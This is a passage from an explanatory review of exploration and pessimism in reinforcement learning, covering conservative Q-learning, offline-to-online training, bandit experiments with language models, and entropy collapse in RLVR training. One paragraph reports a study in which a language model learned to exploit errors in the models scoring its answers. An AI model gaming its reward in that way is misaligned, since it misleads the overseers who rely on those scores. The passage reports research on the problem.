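where π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a and β(a) is that action's share of the data. In the main version of CQL, π is proportional to e^Q. With α = 0.01, the values in the example settle at 0.60 for A and −0.87 for B. The policy still chooses B 19% of the time while the network is learning, but B makes up only 0.1% of the data, and this mismatch produces the large penalty.

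Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value, with high probability. In their tests, CQL scored 110.5 on records that mixed random and expert runs of a hopping robot, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method.

Newer methods have surpassed these scores. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 12 sets of robot data. CQL averages 61.6, while the best method, VIPO, averages 83.6. VIPO is also conservative, but it learns a model of the environment. Other researchers are still refining CQL. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) use several recorded steps in each update, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour and reduces excessive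 pessimism.

Such scores may overstate what an agent can learn from records alone. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many supposedly offline methods were tuned through extensive, undocumented tests in the real environment. A hospital that can't experiment couldn't tune a program this way.

### Is pessimism needed?

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism often isn't necessary. Their first example is a bandit with one known arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and another arm that doesn't appear in the data. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the known arm. Given 100 rounds, their Bayesian agent, which has no such penalty, briefly tries the unknown arm and then keeps whichever looks better. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent if the unknown arm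 is bad and much better if it is good.

But this agent can react to the rewards it receives after training. If it had to commit to one arm in advance, it couldn't use what it learned from trying the unknown one.

Their full method, NEUBAY, learns 100 models of the environment from the recorded data and trains a policy with memory on simulated runs. It achieved the best results to date on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Conservative methods still had higher average scores on each group of tasks. The best method in the comparison scored 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on one set of locomotion tasks, and 73.3 to 64.7 on another. On mazes, the best other method that learns a model of the environment scored 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8. NEUBAY was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with a narrow range of behaviour.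 This fits the theory, since an agent has more to gain from unfamiliar actions when the recorded ones are poor.

Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score on the first set of locomotion tasks, but a large one cut the average from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY also includes some caution without a penalty, because it ends a simulated run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

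### What changes when the agent can act

Suppose the agent with options A and B now starts to act and observe rewards. It still scores A at 0.56 and B at −0.36, so it chooses A. More trials of A shrink A's margin of error but don't change B's score. Even if A stopped giving rewards, its average couldn't fall below 0, nor its score below −0.04, so the agent would still never try B. The dogmatic agent, by contrast, would leave its policy once the rewards stopped. If B's average reward is actually 0.8, the pessimist misses out on 0.2 per step forever, unless a mentor or someone else supplies new data about B.

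Pessimism helps when the data are fixed but becomes an obstacle in live interaction, where each trial produces information the agent can use later. With fixed data, wrongly choosing B has no compensating benefit. In live interaction, an optimistic agent that finds B to be worth only 0.3 gives it up after about 20 trials, having lost about 6 units of reward. If B is worth 0.8, an agent that avoids it loses as much in 30 steps. Optimism is therefore a good choice for an agent with thousands of steps left, but a poor one when only one step remains.

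Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, prove the general result for bandits. If the records contain only one trial of some option, the pessimist's expected regret in some environments is at least 0.07 per round, however long it acts. With K options, the optimist's worst-case total regret over a long run of T rounds grows only like √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The pessimistic customers in the previous section failed for the same reason.

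Sentenac and colleagues tested both rules on 20 arms. The records held 200 trials of each of ten arms, which paid 0.5 on average, and none of the other ten. In one version, all the unrecorded arms paid 0.25, and the pessimist did better over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In another, one unrecorded arm paid 0.75. The pessimist never tries that arm, so its regret is 50 after 200 rounds and 500 after 2,000. It still beat the optimist over 200 rounds, because the optimist used rounds to test the other unrecorded arms, but it did clearly worse over 2,000.

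Their remedy, OTO, switches between the two rules. It keeps a budget, a cautious estimate of how much reward it can give up relative to a safe benchmark. While the budget is positive, it plays the arm with the highest upper bound; otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest lower bound. In the version with the good unrecorded arm, OTO explored throughout the longer run but returned to the pessimistic rule during the shorter one.

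A simulation with real advertising records shows why live tests matter. One program had chosen the ads in the records, and Sentenac and colleagues trained new programs on the results. The best new program had a lower prediction error than the old one on the recorded ads (0.566 against 0.666) but a higher error on a fair sample of ads (0.640 against 0.394). When one of the candidates was better than the old program, pessimism earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and optimism earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better of the two each time.

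### Why conservative agents forget what they learned

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has a different problem when training moves online. The agent acts partly at random, so it does try unfamiliar actions, but because it underestimates its current policy, a worse action can look better. Suppose the policy is worth 0.8 and CQL estimates it at 0.2. If the agent tries an action worth 0.4, its estimate for that action rises towards 0.4, so the action looks better than the policy and the agent switches to it. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed that performance fell when online training began and recovered as the estimates rose to a realistic level.

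Their remedy changes one line of the program. In the term that lowers the values of the policy's actions, they replace Q(s, a) with max(Q(s, a), V(s)), where V(s) is the value of the recorded behaviour from that state. If the recorded behaviour is worth 0.5, the penalty no longer pushes the estimate for the policy below 0.5, so the action worth 0.4 doesn't look better than the policy's.

Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. They measured regret on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

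| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then online training without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Online training from scratch, with the records added | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Dropping the pessimistic penalty once the agent could act was worse than keeping it. Cal-QL helps most when the records cover a narrow range of behaviour. With diverse records, CQL's estimates were already realistic and the two methods did about equally well.

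Later papers differ on what to carry over from offline training. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that keeping CQL's penalty can limit final performance, but that removing the old records from online training often causes performance to drop sharply early on. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value estimate prepared specifically for online use. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains only a policy offline and starts learning values when the agent goes online. When an agent in its comparison reused values from offline training, its estimates stayed too low throughout the online phase.

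*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) also finds little benefit in pretrained values. The records contain evidence of what the old policy's actions were worth, but the agent needs values for the better policy it is trying to learn. Underestimation may not fully explain the early drop. *OGPO* (2026) found that estimates swung both too high and too low during online training, and that pessimistic updates alone didn't prevent the drop.

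Some of these disagreements may come from differences between the tasks. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that online training should preserve the better of the pretrained policy and the recorded behaviour, while leaving the agent free to change. The paper's predictions agreed with the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of the results in 3.

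When an agent's live actions can do harm, it may need both pessimism and optimism. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that is pessimistic about safety and gets a bonus for exploring. More pessimism made the agent keep to its safety limits more reliably but reduced exploration. The agent failed to expand the range of actions known to be safe when the bonus was too small, and spent too much time exploring when it was too large.

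Staying close to the recorded data doesn't guarantee safety in later online training, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a language model on recorded preferences between answers, using three different strengths of penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Each version then trained online on maths problems, with other models scoring its answers. The version with the strongest penalty began online training with the least varied answers, yet the scoring models disagreed more about them, and it learned to exploit scoring errors faster.

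## 2024 to 2026: exploration in language models and their training

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can act as an agent without further training if a program describes a task in its prompt, carries out the action the model writes and adds the result to the next prompt. The network doesn't change during this process, so the model's expectations come from its earlier training and its evidence comes from the prompt. Developers can also change the network by rewarding good answers. In both cases, the model may never try the best option.

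### Bandits in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. One button paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. The 32 prompt designs differed, for example, in whether they hinted at the need to explore and whether they let the model reason in writing before it chose.

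Total reward over 100 rounds is too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures, runs in which the model never chose the best button in the second half. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 failed in half of its ten runs, about as often as the greedy algorithm (48%) and far more often than UCB1 (2%) or Thompson sampling (1%). Over 500 rounds, it failed in more than 60% of 20 runs. Two prompts that asked for probabilities instead of a single button prevented these failures, but GPT-4 then kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

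The only setup that worked combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning and a summary of each button's average reward. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every past round instead of the averages.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of poor exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the largest model tried only 6.5 arms on average, and hardly any new ones after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, it tried about 2.5. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, they took the greedy action 64% of the time. The smallest model instead mostly copied whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action had earned little reward.

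Adding randomness to the output is a crude way to make a model explore. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At 0, the model always writes its most probable next token. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B had suffix failures in 90% of runs and chose the best arm in 10% of rounds, as would happen if it kept its first choice for all 500 rounds. A temperature of 1 barely helped. At 1.5 the failures disappeared, but the model produced more invalid actions and didn't settle reliably on the best arm. DORA instead has the model list different actions and picks among them, less randomly over time. It had no suffix failures, and its regret was 29, compared with 35 at temperature 1.5, 90 at temperature 0 and 18 for UCB1.

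### Do newer models explore better?

By early 2025, results differed widely between models. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) found that most models explored no better than a random agent, while *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 did better than humans in an open-ended task. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that reason before answering explored about as much as people in a simple two-armed bandit. In a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the models were worse than people at choosing the arms they knew least about.

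*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that repeatedly handed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In most of 30 runs, GPT-4 and GPT-5 settled on one helper within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and stayed with it for nearly all 50 rounds. This early commitment is stronger evidence of a failure to explore than a wrong final choice, because even after 25 questions to each helper, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five.

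*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on larger search problems. In one, the model had 48 queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low peaks and one high, narrow peak. A simple program that spread 80% of its queries over the whole range and spent the rest near the best point found scored 0.97 out of 1. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 0.72. In a search through a branching tree, the program scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.63. More reasoning didn't always help. On the hidden curve, the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 0.77 with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with medium reasoning.

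Splitting the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 raised GPT-5's score on the tree to 0.94. This helps a model that commits to its first promising branch, because it gets four first choices, but an ideal searcher could gain nothing, since it could make the same queries in a single run. Regular summaries of what the model had tried also helped, as they had with GPT-4 in 2024. They raised a small Qwen model's score on the hidden curve from 0.33 to as much as 0.62.

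The strongest recent models explore unfamiliar games far better than earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no stated rules or goal. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs on a first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September.

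Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model achieved this score with OpenAI's own harness. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program and check it against everything that had happened so far, which brought scores on the public games to about 99%.

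These scores show that current models can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. They don't quite settle the question of early commitment in bandits. In a bandit, a model commits early when it already has an arm that gives fairly good rewards, but a player who hasn't solved a level has no satisfactory option to fall back on.

### Labels that act as a prior

The names of the arms can stop a model from exploring. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25. A single try of each arm is enough to find the best one. They labelled the arms with random strings, with ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or with descriptions. In some runs they swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The table gives regret for a task in which the model recommends clothes, as a share of the largest possible regret:

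| Player | Random strings | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB1, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A regret of 1.00 means that OLMo chose the worst arm on every turn of every run. The belief that the labels are accurate misleads the model here. When the arm called "Highest" pays 25, the model can conclude that the others pay even less, and no further reward from that arm will contradict that conclusion. Each figure for the language models averages only ten runs, but the largest differences are far too big to be chance.

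Qwen and OLMo explored much more when Austin and colleagues shifted the payoffs to −25, −50 and −75. Initial estimates of zero likewise increase exploration in Q-learning when rewards are negative.

The same expectations help when they are right. With correct ranks, Qwen and OLMo had almost no regret, while UCB1 had to try the worse arms. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models are useful for suggesting which options to try from a very large set with meaningful descriptions. However, every model they tested did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from data.

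A model can also choose tests that are unlikely to prove its hypothesis wrong. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), where models try to discover a hidden rule, GPT-5.2-Chat showed confirmation bias at a rate of 20% in games it won and 50% in games it lost. Harder games could explain part of that difference.

Training can make models explore more. When Schmied and colleagues rewarded Gemma 2 for its results in bandits, it explored more, but still not optimally. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained explicitly to explore their surroundings also did better at later tasks. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandits often had lower regret than the UCB algorithm they had learned to imitate, but they sometimes gave up on an arm after a few bad results, like Rothschild's seller.

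### Training a model on its own answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a problem and the program scores each 1 or 0. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this process as a bandit whose arms are possible answers, with the model's probabilities determining which arms it pulls.

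Suppose the model writes the correct answer to a problem with a probability of one in a million, and training takes 16,000 samples. The chance that the correct answer appears at least once is

**1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%.**

An even chance of sampling the rare correct answer at least once would take about 693,000 samples. If every sampled answer scores 0, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Training on other problems may still help, because the same network answers all of them, and a method it learns on an easier problem can make the rare answer more likely.

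Training also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y. With two equally likely answers, the entropy is 1 bit, but a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A steep fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

Training can make a model stop using a method even when that method works. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and both are correct. Training rewards A six times as often, so the model uses A more and more until it hardly ever uses B. This does no harm on that problem, but B may be the only method that works on another one.

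*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens in answers that scored above average. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a smaller group, the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. Leaving these tokens out of training stopped the fall in entropy in all three models it tested.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

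*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model no longer ever solves the second problem.

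Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because for 24 of 25 of the hardest problems it solved on another benchmark, the original model gave at least one answer with correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can.

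Pass@k can fall even when training makes some problems newly solvable, because others can become unsolvable at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems on which all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities.

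*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will occur mainly on problems that the original model rarely solves. If the model produces the correct answer 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples will not contain it, so training can settle on a wrong approach before the correct one appears.

The outcome also depends on the task and the training method. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), the original model's score on analogy problems rose from about 0.10 with one attempt to 0.65 with 128. Almost all the trained versions scored about 0.85 regardless of the number of attempts, so they had lost nearly all useful variety, but they still solved more problems than the original. One version improved from 0.55 to 0.85 with more attempts, so it kept some variety.

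The dispute is partly about words, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, so in principle reinforcement learning only changes existing probabilities. But raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two lets the model solve a problem that it couldn't have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. The models that Yue and colleagues tested were also small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, although this doesn't show how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

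### Keeping answers varied

The most direct remedy is to add an entropy term to the training objective, which rewards the model for spreading probability across more outputs. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a term with a fixed weight isn't enough to prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that sampling at a higher temperature only delays it.

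Another approach loosens a safety limit called clipping. Standard methods stop rewarding increases in a token's probability within an update once it has risen by a set factor, often 1.2. A rare token therefore gains little per update, and needs 22 rewarded updates to go from 1% to 50%. Raising only the upper limit, to 1.28 for example, reduces that to 16. This makes rare successes common sooner, but it doesn't help the model find the first one.

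Some methods favour answers that the model has rarely given before, like the novelty bonuses in other deep learning agents. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) adds noise to the network's parameters, so that the model generates a whole answer with a slightly different policy. This improved pass@k for large k and made answers more varied, but the basic version of the method lowered accuracy for small k.

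*FG-ExPO* (2026) concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability and adjusts how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Compared with a standard method on six maths benchmarks, it raised average pass@1 by 0.46 points and pass@32 by 2.16 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 1.15 and 2.66 points for a model with 8 billion. The larger gains at pass@32 suggest that the method preserves variety, although all four gains are small.

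None of these methods is likely to find a one-in-a-million answer. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes methods that bring in outside information, such as a known solution, when every sampled answer fails, but calls them expensive and hard to scale. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), the model being trained completes an answer started by another model, which doesn't have to be the stronger of the two. Suppose the rare answer begins with a step that the model being trained takes once in 100,000 attempts, after which it succeeds one time in ten. If the other model supplies that step, 16,000 samples should contain about 1,600 successes.

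### How far the comparison with a dogmatic prior goes

Like a universal prior, a pretrained model gives almost every answer a positive probability, but the probability of a good answer can be so small that training never tests it. As with the dogmatic prior, outside evidence can correct this, whether it comes from a forced pull or from another model's first step.

The reasons for the neglect differ, however. The dogmatic agent avoids an action because it expects hell to follow, but a low sampling probability does not imply such an expectation. A model may almost never begin a proof with an unusual substitution and still recognise the proof as correct when shown it. There is also no hell in this kind of training, since a wrong answer scores 0 and the next attempt starts afresh.

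The training rule isn't Bayes-optimal planning either, because it never calculates what a trial would be worth. It samples answers in proportion to their probability, so at first it behaves more like Thompson sampling with a bad prior, which delays a trial without ruling it out. But there are three further differences:

- Bayes' rule leaves the dogmatic agent's belief about an untried arm where it was. Training can make an untried answer rarer without any evidence against it. If a common correct answer rises from 40% to 94% and the rest shrink in proportion, a rare one falls from 1% to 0.1%.
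- One good reward from the second arm destroys the belief in hell. One rewarded sample makes a rare answer only slightly more likely. If each success multiplies its probability by 1.2, an answer that starts at one in a million needs about six million samples to become common.
- The dogmatic agent leaves its policy once it expects almost no reward from it. When all of a model's answers to a problem score 0, the group comparison gives it no reason to change.

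The case with swapped labels is closer to a dogmatic prior, because the model seems to act on a false expectation about reward, and its own choices keep it from correcting that expectation. But the false expectation may not fully explain the behavior. When Austin and colleagues added a warning that the labels might be misleading, exploration tended to rise only slightly. It rose much more when they also told the models to explore.
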